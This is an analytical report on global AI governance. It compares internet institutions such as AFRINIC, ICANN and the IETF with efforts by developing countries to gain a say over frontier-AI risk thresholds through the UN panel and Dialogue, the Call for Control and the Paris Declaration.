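AFRINIC has continued to provide services throughout. The receiver approved new allocations, and the registry ended 2025 with $20.4 million in cash. Its members met in Cape Town in November 2026 to discuss address policy. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports that they agreed to renew their engagement. Africans still write the region's address rules, but a court in one country can suspend much of the authority needed to apply them.

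### Why AFRINIC was so exposed

Barhoumi and colleagues blame much of AFRINIC's trouble on its legal form. The registry has a continental role but is an ordinary Mauritian company, without the immunity that international organisations often have. Legal form can't be the whole explanation, since the other registries are also private bodies under national law and none has gone three years without a board. Immunity might also leave a member with a genuine complaint nowhere to take it.

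Internal weaknesses made the legal exposure worse. The study's interviewees described gaps in AFRINIC's bylaws and membership contract, and said that insiders had profited from improper allocations before the dispute with Cloud Innovation began. One estimated that only five to ten members usually voted in elections. The study concludes that legal vulnerability was necessary for the crisis but not sufficient, which fits the comparison with LACNIC. Timing also mattered, because AFRINIC was still handing out blocks of more than a million addresses after LACNIC had cut its limit to 1,024. By then, a Latin American applicant could not have built up a comparable holding.

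AFRINIC's experience shows that once a resource becomes valuable, the institution in charge needs more than its own supply of the resource and skilled engineers. It also needs honest staff, clear contracts, an active membership and enough money to defend its decisions. The domain and exchange-point cases tested these requirements less.

### Rescuing a registry from outside

Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, proposed placing a council of state regulators over AFRINIC. ICANN signed an agreement to support Smart Africa's work but later retreated under criticism. Barhoumi and colleagues report Milton Mueller's view that nobody would have suggested similar state oversight for the European registry. Most of their interviewees preferred that AFRINIC stay independent of governments but have stronger institutions and some political support.

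ICANN and the registries have also been revising their own rules. The current rules, which ICANN's board adopted in 2001, set ten criteria for recognising a registry but no procedure for withdrawing recognition, according to Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*, published in September 2026, proposes audits every five years and a rehabilitation plan for a registry in serious breach. If the plan failed, ICANN could withdraw recognition with the support of two thirds of the other four registries, meaning three of them.

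This would give AFRINIC's members some protection against a captured or failing registry. It would also let ICANN and three registries from other regions decide whether Africa's registry keeps its status, though they would have to publish their reasons.

The draft also allows another operator to take over a registry's services for up to 90 days in an emergency, if ICANN and two thirds of the registries agree. This would suit a flood or a technical collapse better than a crisis like AFRINIC's, in which the registry had no board for nearly three years but services mostly continued. An emergency operator might also need data that a Mauritian court had ordered AFRINIC not to release, and ICANN's rules cannot override such an order.

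## Which lessons from the internet apply to AI thresholds?

Developing countries won lasting control over their country-code domains partly because Kenya could change the rules for .ke without affecting Brazil. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen can affect every country, so this success may be hard to repeat. The table shows whether the conditions behind eight lessons from the internet also hold for AI thresholds.

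| Lesson from the internet | Condition behind it | Does it hold for AI thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| Those who write the first rules keep much of their influence | Private experts close to one government started before others had organised | Yes, but with two leading governments |
| Calling a choice technical keeps out many of the people it affects | Technical rules also contained value judgements | Yes, more strongly |
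| Early choices are hard to reverse | Everyone had to stay compatible with equipment already in use | Partly |
| A threat to leave can win concessions | The network lost value for everyone if a country left | Mostly no |
| An objection counts most when nothing can happen without consent | A central body had to approve each new domain | No |
| Anyone with the skill and time can challenge a draft | Drafts and arguments were public | No |
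| Countries keep control of what they can run themselves | One country's choices had little effect on others | Only for some harms |
| A long campaign can still pay off | The disputed arrangement changed slowly | No for capability thresholds, perhaps for risk thresholds |

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Department of Defense funded from the late 1960s. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that an informal group of graduate students, rather than officials or contractors, designed the network's first communication protocol. AI thresholds also come from private experts, but investors fund most of the work, and China has its own leading developers. A small group already controls the rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The most widely used standard for connecting agents to other software belongs to a foundation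 that limits its top membership tier to eight companies. All eight are American, and their representatives make up all but one of the foundation's leaders. At the IETF, by contrast, a randomly chosen committee of contributors can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

IETF engineers could defend their authority over technical choices by showing that a protocol worked. AI risk thresholds can't be tested this way, because nobody can responsibly release a dangerous model to see whether a pandemic follows. Experts also disagree about what to measure. In Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), a record of a debate at the Internet Governance Forum, Meta's Melinda Claybaugh says there is no agreement on what the risks of AI are or how to quantify them. She was arguing for more attention to the benefits of AI, but this lack of agreement is also a reason to let more people help set thresholds,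 since companies can't claim that science has settled where the limit should be.

**Early choices.** In the 1980s the internet's protocols had a rival called OSI, which the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM supported. It failed, partly because so many people already used the internet. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over the protocols they hoped to replace. A company can rewrite an AI threshold much more easily than the internet's users could switch protocols, and OpenAI is doing so. But it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers a trained model consists of) once people have downloaded them. Definitions can also spread and become hard to change. New York dropped its own figures for catastrophic harm in favour of California's, and the next legislature may well copy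 them too. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that standards reflect their writers' assumptions, while everyone else pays to adapt.

Threatening to leave gives a country less leverage over AI developers than it did over ICANN. China's separate domain endings put pressure on ICANN because a single internet was worth more to everyone than several. Charles Mok, who once chaired an ICANN body for Asia-Pacific users, writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that people used to want "one world, one Internet", but that nobody sane wants "one world, one AI". If Indonesia blocked an American model, the model would work just as well in Texas. The developer would lose some customers but could still set its next threshold without Indonesia's consent.

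African governments could keep .africa from an applicant they did not support because ICANN's rules required their support in advance. No such rule covered .amazon, which went to the company Amazon despite objections from the Amazon countries. No international body has to approve a frontier model before its release, so Peru and Ghana have no approval to block. If governments ever create such a body, its most important rule may be what happens to a model when they can't agree.

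**Open drafts.** Anyone can read the IETF's drafts and mailing lists, but METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that the company redacted. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A statistician in Dhaka might have helped but had no access to it. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, draws on WSIS and NETmundial to recommend consultations in several languages and regional meetings linked to global debates. Those practices would improve public debate about acceptable risk, but they can't replace missing test results.

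**Local control.** A lax AI threshold can hurt people who have never used the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for a framework centred on the UN. Internet security has a comparable problem, since a flaw in one network can endanger thousands of others. But a country can also control some AI harms on its own. If a hospital's translation tool makes dangerous mistakes in Amharic, Ethiopia's regulator can ban the tool without anyone else's agreement.

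AI is changing much faster than control of the internet's root did. When Brazil challenged American control of the root in 2013, ten years after the Geneva summit, the arrangement was still largely the same. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, measured mostly on software tasks. At that rate, tasks would become about 84 times longer in the 23 months between the Geneva and Tunis summits. The 22 years from Geneva to the 2025 review would contain 73 doublings, far too many for a sensible forecast. Even in the ten months between the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the second, due in May 2027, task length would increase nearly sevenfold.

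The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure suggests how quickly a capability test can become outdated, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

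A risk threshold can last longer than a capability threshold. Evaluators would have to keep revising their tests, but a limit of, for example, one additional pathogen attack in 500 years could still make sense several generations of models later. Slow diplomacy is therefore less of an obstacle to agreeing on risk thresholds. Governments would still have to start negotiating, and *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia* (Puliafito, 2026) traces ten years of stalled proposals back to a Japanese initiative at a G7 meeting in April 2016.

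### What developing countries can bargain with

Access to customers bears most directly on thresholds, because a government can require companies to meet a safety standard before they sell in its country. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries without international certification, much as they refuse flights from countries that lack certification from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. India may have a large enough market to do this alone, since Sam Altman described it in 2025 as OpenAI's second-largest. But many Indian users pay nothing, so if OpenAI were shut out, it would lose a smaller share of its revenue than of its users.

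Smaller countries would need to act together, perhaps through the African Union, and keep to their agreement if a company offered one of them a better deal. A ban would also deny their own people a useful tool. It would cover only what the company sells in those countries, so it would not stop the company from training a dangerous model or releasing it elsewhere, unless the lost sales were large enough to change its plans.

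Sites and electricity could matter more for training. A government that hosts a data center controls the permits and can influence the power supply, so it could demand reports on large training runs or access for inspectors. This would give Brazil or Kenya real influence if a company trained frontier models there. A host government has much less say over thresholds if the data center only runs models that are already trained. Countries also compete for these investments, and a government that asks for inspections may lose the project to a neighbor that doesn't.

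Minerals are less directly connected to thresholds. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Chile is the largest producer of copper. But the ore passes through refiners, component makers and server manufacturers before an AI company uses the finished servers. An export ban would probably hurt carmakers and builders before it affected OpenAI. Countries that process minerals have more leverage. In 2025 China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, used export limits to win relief from some American controls on chip-design software.

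Mineral exporters might instead trade supplies for membership of a group such as Pax Silica, a US-led effort to coordinate the resources and raw materials needed for computing. Schoemaker thinks such groups can work for states with something to trade but describes them as queues for everyone else. He adds that countries often have to give up what they hoped to protect in order to join. A government could ask for a role in setting thresholds in return for its cobalt, but it would probably ask for refineries and jobs first.

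At the UN, developing countries have enough votes to create a body or adopt a definition of intolerable risk. Either could affect thresholds indirectly through the companies' Seoul commitments, but those cover only international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined. A General Assembly resolution would not bind the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise concludes that the UN's current process cannot impose binding limits on the US or China. Schoemaker notes that the states with the least leverage are defending the UN most strongly.

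Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer an alternative to American services. When asked how AI governance could avoid a new digital colonialism, Mok answers that this time "we have China". Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation counted 434 large language models in China, according to Digital Watch. A second supplier helps a government bargain over prices and languages, and the government's researchers can test open weights without the developer's permission.

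However, a country that uses open-weight models as leverage to get cheaper access may make stricter thresholds harder to achieve. A government that threatens to switch to a model with weaker safeguards gives its current supplier a reason to relax its own, which OpenAI's framework allows in some cases. An attacker can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, whatever threshold another company has set.

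A joint condition on market access is therefore the most promising way to influence thresholds directly, but the countries would need to specify a limit and test models against it. Chatham House recommends that groups of countries pool computing resources and expertise. It cites Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 collaborative research projects with Latin American and African partners. The aim is to reduce dependence on the US and China, but countries could also use the pooled computers and staff to evaluate models.

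### Is the internet the right comparison?

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful example of shared governance for a global technology. It argues that ICANN follows several principles associated with the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage resources such as fisheries and forests. For example, the people affected by the rules help write them, and penalties increase in steps. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects that ICANN deals with an exceptionally narrow and easily defined kind of dispute. This objection is strong because two applicants for .africa at least agree on what they are competing for, while governments and companies disagree about which AI risks need a threshold at all. ICANN also earns recurring income from domain names, which Mok credits with sustaining open participation. AI governance has no obvious equivalent source of income.

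Mok nevertheless hopes that AI governance can become more bottom-up, as internet governance was. Sophia Bekele, who led DotConnectAfrica's failed bid for the .africa domain, replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that anyone seeking lessons from ICANN should look at the cases brought against it. She accused Mok of treating Western institutions as a template. He answered that she had misread him and that ICANN could not be a model for AI. Bekele has a personal stake in the argument, but her organisation won its independent review and still lost the domain. A right to appeal an AI company's threshold could be just as disappointing if the panel could find fault with a decision but not change it.

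In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues that AI testing institutes should develop much as internet security teams did. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own response teams, which then formed an association to share information. Komaitis wants the testing institutes to use common methods so that an evaluation in Nairobi is comparable with one in London.

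Komaitis is more cautious about a proposal that more than 30 mostly European countries signed in September 2026. The signatories want to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. He worries that too few institutions can check companies' claims, so governments depend on the companies for evidence. That is why it makes sense to build expertise first. But an institute in Nairobi could show that a model was too dangerous and still have no way to stop its release in California.

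Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) leave a similar gap in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They praise WSIS for avoiding a treaty and central rule-making, and they do not want the UN to govern AI standards. They also criticise WSIS for producing too little action and accountability. Many developing countries would link that failure to the lack of central authority, which the G77 still calls unfinished business.

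Other researchers look to nuclear weapons for lessons, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of these works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still be useful as a warning. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. China could easily see a US-led system of AI thresholds in the same way.

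The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better, but only once the superpowers saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics also say the nuclear regime divides the world into tiers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI versions of this treaty and of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, along with a US-led partnership. Developing countries would want to know whether they would help write such a system's rules or mainly have to follow them.

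Aviation offers a better precedent for enforcement. ICAO sets safety standards and checks whether states apply them. Every member state votes in its assembly, although a smaller elected council adopts the standards. A country can protect itself by refusing unsafe aircraft, because aircraft need its permission to enter its airspace. Ghana could similarly refuse to allow the sale of an unsafe chatbot, but that would not protect it from a pathogen that someone makes abroad with a model's help.

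Climate change is the closest parallel to AI in how it distributes harm, since countries that did little to cause it may suffer most. Ho and colleagues suggest an AI body modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They caution that research on advanced AI risks is much more limited. The panel assesses evidence but does not set limits. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to keep warming to 1.5°C, after years of pressure from small island states that considered 2°C too dangerous. These states had little market power and produced few emissions, yet they helped to tighten a global limit on risk. They could not make larger countries meet it, and emissions continued to rise.

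## How have developing countries sought a say over frontier AI so far?

Developing countries do not appear to have proposed a figure for AI risk comparable to the specific warming limit that small island states sought in the climate talks. They have mostly asked for a role in making the rules and for the means to build and test AI themselves. They have pursued these goals through expert networks, summits, the UN and smaller coalitions. More of them now attend the discussions, but none of these routes has given them a vote on a threshold.

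### Kenya's seat among the testers

Several governments run institutes that test frontier models and cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK now chairs the network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya is the only African member. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that Kenya was also the only member from the Global South. He thought many rich countries also had little influence, because "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

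The network's members mainly work on methods. In one exercise, they used a common method to test language models in different languages and compared the results. A researcher from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, said at a UN meeting in July 2026 that the exercise produced richer evidence than any one country could gather alone, according to *Thematic discussion 3*, the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting.

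Work of this kind can affect how a company applies its thresholds. For example, a model might refuse to help with a pathogen when asked in English but comply when asked in Swahili. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English would overestimate them, and a Kenyan evaluator might be the first to notice. Kenya can therefore influence the evidence, but the network does not set the thresholds, and developers are free to ignore its methods. Kenya also joined only on its own behalf, so its membership does little for Malawi or Togo.

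Most developing countries have no institute that could join. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, expects many will not have one in the near term. At the New Delhi meeting, her group launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI with partners including ITS Rio in Brazil and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The network's first five projects cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms, government purchasing, evaluation methods and AI tools for health workers.

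Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot that relies on literal translation could miss that she may need urgent care.

The five projects are closer to what Orembo calls deployment risks, and none concerns a capability threshold. This is a reasonable choice for organisations that know local clinics well, since measuring whether a model helps people make a pathogen takes laboratories, security and usually the developer's cooperation. The project on purchasing may prove the most powerful, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a tool that fails its tests. That would give the ministry control over what it uses, though not over what a developer releases elsewhere.

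The new network will also have to compete with others for attention. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras observed that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, including in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. A country with few qualified evaluators can't usefully send them to every network.

### The New Delhi commitments

The launch took place at the AI summit that India hosted that month, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. India used the summit to get two promises from frontier AI companies, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments. Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission said the companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well models perform in many languages. Most existing tests are mainly in English, he said, while India alone has 22 official languages.

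Hosting a summit gives a government some control over the agenda. At the 2024 Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, companies promised to publish thresholds. In New Delhi, they made promises about usage data and testing in more languages, which mattered more to India. These promises could still improve thresholds indirectly. The tests would show where safeguards fail, and the data could reduce the guesswork about how many people seek dangerous help, if companies included the requests their models refused.

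But the companies still choose the levels, and India has no obvious way to enforce the promises. Amir Banifatemi of the IT services company Cognizant complained at the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Even willing companies will struggle with the number of languages. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton called it a challenge to extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and sustain it. Companies will probably start with languages that have many paying users, so Hindi speakers may benefit well before Tigrinya speakers.

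Attendance at these meetings has grown. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office recalled that a small group had met at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and that more than 100 countries now took part in the discussions. Other developing countries will have to wait for a chance to set the agenda, since Switzerland will host the next summit, in June 2027.

### The UN's scientific panel

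In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, so developing countries have a vote on who assesses the evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members come from all five UN regions and that the selection covered 140 countries. The panel includes researchers from Cabo Verde, Ethiopia and South Africa (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

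According to the United Nations, all the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. An Ethiopian scientist on the panel therefore does not represent Ethiopia, but can still point out that a test ignores local hospitals.

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. One of its main themes is that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The length of the software tasks that AI agents could handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel also found that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

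Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, told governments in Geneva that the panel had examined 40 sets of governance rules and ethical guidelines. Few had been tested to see whether they worked, and the companies that built the AI usually did the testing. She added that developing countries rely on models they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own needs.

These findings support the case for outside scrutiny of thresholds, but the panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicise its work. Their caution is understandable, since governments that disagree about regulation are more likely to accept a common account of the evidence if it does not come with policy advice. But deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so someone other than the panel has to make it. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the Dialogue's session on safety, said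 that the panel provides the evidence and the Dialogue "provides the direction".

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The delegations included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led the process. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the ambassadors received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, over half of them from Asia and Africa.

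Even so, not everyone who wanted to speak could. Geetha Raju of IIT Madras was due to speak in the safety session but could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement and explained her absence. Delegates from Botswana and Togo were on the list of speakers but did not come forward when the chairs called on them. Austria and Bulgaria also missed their turns, so this was not only a problem for poor countries. But two other large technology meetings took place in Geneva that week, and a small delegation could easily have had to choose between meetings.

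At the session, several governments objected to how others define safety. Pakistan's delegate complained that a small number of states and firms set the standards, partly through national safety institutes "in which most of the world has no voice", and wanted the UN to develop safety norms instead. Bangladesh asked for an equal voice for developing countries and for binding legal obligations. Brazil wanted developing countries to help shape the rules as full participants, but also defended each state's right to regulate in its own way.

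Brazil's position contains a tension that the other governments share. A common threshold for pathogens would restrict what each country could allow, including countries that wanted a looser one. Ethiopia and Brazil both asked for "interoperability", meaning that different national rules should work together without being identical. This works fairly well for documents and incident reports, but less well for a danger that crosses borders.

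The CSIRO researcher, who is also a member of the UN panel, came closest to discussing thresholds directly. She argued that developers should not deploy a system if its risk was "above the threshold set by the government", but she did not specify which government. When a Californian company sells a model in Nigeria, at least two governments could set the threshold, and an attacker who misuses the model might live in a third country.

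The two ambassadors published their summary in September. Thresholds are not among the four areas of emerging agreement they identified, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as follows:

- AI offers benefits for development but also has wide-ranging risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions remain, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
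- Governments and others must protect human rights, especially those of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could agree with all four and still allow any level of risk from a frontier model. The ambassadors also acknowledged continuing disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The summary is not binding. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments did not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight.

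According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had wanted the summary to go further and include "red lines", or outright prohibitions, on, among other things, AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Enforcing such a prohibition would need a capability threshold, because someone has to decide how much help counts as enhancing a threat.

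Children's safety was easier to agree on. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the recurring themes. In his speech, which the United Nations published, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge that no company should release an AI system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Nobody gave the Dialogue an equally specific proposal on frontier risks.

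### Why access came first

The consultations before Geneva help explain the summary. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This group included all governments, so the result does not show what developing countries alone wanted. But the statements in Geneva suggest similar priorities. *Dialogue as Governance*, a legal analysis on the blog EJIL: Talk! (2026), identifies universal access to AI as the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. It found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with threats to peace or security.

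Activists from the Global South had different priorities from governments, but most of the activists' priorities were also about who gains from AI. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) sets out five demands, including publicly owned computing power, an end to corporate impunity and "common but differentiated responsibilities". The G77 had failed to get that last principle into the UN's internet review seven months earlier. None of the statement's five headings concerns dangerous capabilities.

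Developing countries' limited attention to thresholds is better explained by a lack of capacity to assess AI than by a lack of interest. As Pakistan's delegate said in the safety session, "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." A government without evaluators has little to contribute to a debate about test results, so it makes sense to ask for evaluators first. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, quotes Aneja describing weak oversight capacity as one of the least-discussed gaps between countries.

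However, capacity-building can mean either evaluators or cheaper access to chatbots, and money spent on access does little to develop evaluators. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for treating access to AI as desirable in itself, without asking who profits from it or whether it works. They also want the UN to move from discussion to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. But, as they acknowledge, the Dialogue has no legal authority over the companies or their home governments.

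A White House adviser represented the United States in Geneva and gave a speech that emphasised adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta regard this low-level participation as close to absence. Developing countries could voice their views, but the government with the most power over frontier developers did not have to answer them.

### The Call for Control

By September 2026, some leaders were ready to discuss thresholds in a smaller group. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, support verification and "convene states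 when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Five of the states are low- or middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Of these, only Kenya and South Africa belong to the G77. No country from Latin America or South Asia signed. The text remained open to other leaders, and Komaitis counted more than 30 signatory countries, still mostly European.

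The proposed institution could give developing countries a more useful role than the Dialogue does. If it had existed in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, the declaration might have led to a meeting where Kenya and other states could ask what safeguards were in place.

Developing countries would still join after the most important decisions had been made. The signatories do not specify who would set the thresholds, who would declare that one had been crossed or what states could do when they met. If companies kept control of setting thresholds and declaring them crossed, a developer could avoid a meeting by setting its threshold higher. The Call asks governments only to explore the idea, so even a meeting is some way off.

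The American government quickly made clear that it opposed anything stronger. Two days after the launch, France chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His position resembles the condition the United States set in 2014, that no intergovernmental organisation could take over the root of the domain name system.

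Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can in principle bind every state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The two countries also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that month, in which no other country took part.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Sierra Leone was the only developing country among them and the only African signatory. Neither Kenya nor South Africa signed.

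| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Low- and middle-income states | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | Sierra Leone |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
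| Major absences | United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria; France, Japan and the UK at launch | United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria; Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |
| Thresholds | States to meet when one is crossed | Not mentioned |
| Offer to non-signatories | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation; a possible UN-based institution | Published test findings and a public repository of testing tools |

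The Paris text is more practical than the Call. The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. An evaluator in Dhaka could use all of this even if her government had not signed anything. But she would not see the sensitive findings, which are probably the ones that matter most for biological weapons.

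The passage on liability may be the most valuable for a country like Sierra Leone. The policymakers who signed recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If governments acted on this, victims in Freetown might be able to claim compensation from a foreign developer. So far the signatories have only recognised the need for such laws, and they do not include the United States, where most of the largest developers are based.

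Early warnings are another gap. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates had pointed out in Geneva that when an AI system fails in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will hear about it. The Paris signatories want alerts about serious incidents to pass faster between companies and governments, and from one government to another. But they do not promise to alert countries outside the group.

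The declaration also commits its signatories to standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. How much this concedes to governments depends on which authorities count as competent. Sierra Leone could set its own conditions if the term covers the regulator in each country where a company sells its model. But if it means the regulator in the developer's home country, the declaration mostly confirms the existing position.

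By signing the declaration in Paris, Sierra Leone's government gained direct contact with the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which few governments of its size can expect. It also gained some say in the work that follows, but no stated power over thresholds. The day after the signing, Anthropic said its research threshold had been met, and the declaration did not require the company to consult the other signatories first.

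Developing countries also have offers from the two largest AI powers, the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador were among the countries that joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Both groups offer cooperation on technology and investment, which finance ministers may value more than discussions of risk thresholds.

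### What governments asked for in September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the West and China, including some from the Security Council meeting. The statements differ on who should make the rules and whether frontier AI needs stricter limits.

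Barbados made the broadest claim to participation. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". That would give every state at least a voice, though not necessarily a vote. Barbados was also due to host the UN panel's second in-person meeting in November.

South Africa asked for a stake in the rules for the whole continent. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked this to Africa's minerals, which he wanted Africans to process at home. The Democratic Republic of the Congo similarly linked AI infrastructure to its cobalt. South Africa had already signed the Call for Control, so, unlike most of the others, it supported both a role for Africa and stronger checks on frontier models.

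Pakistan was open to slowing frontier AI but worried about who would control the pace. "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council. The concern is reasonable, because leading companies that agreed to slow down together could also protect their lead, and a limit on training could stop a developer in Lahore that started late from ever catching up. But the concern applies less to a threshold based on a model's ability to make pathogens, since a model could be very useful to a Pakistani hospital or business without crossing it.

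Nigeria was much less receptive to talk of danger. In the president's speech, delivered by Vice President Kashim Shettima, the government refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Shettima acknowledged that AI could be used in war, but he spent more time on what it could do for healthcare, schools and farms. Two years earlier in Seoul, Nigeria had agreed to help develop shared risk thresholds. The two positions are compatible, since a country can want a strict limit on a few extreme risks and few restrictions on everything else, but Nigeria did not ask for such a limit in the speech.

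India had signed the same Seoul statement. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, now defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them according to its own priorities. This claim to control at home does not address how India and other countries would limit risks from each other's models.

Argentina opposed early regulation altogether. President Javier Milei argued that government control over AI would let some people limit what everyone else could create. He promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, along with tax incentives. This might attract companies facing strict limits elsewhere. His policy conflicts with the Paris Declaration's idea that people harmed across a border should know whom to hold responsible.

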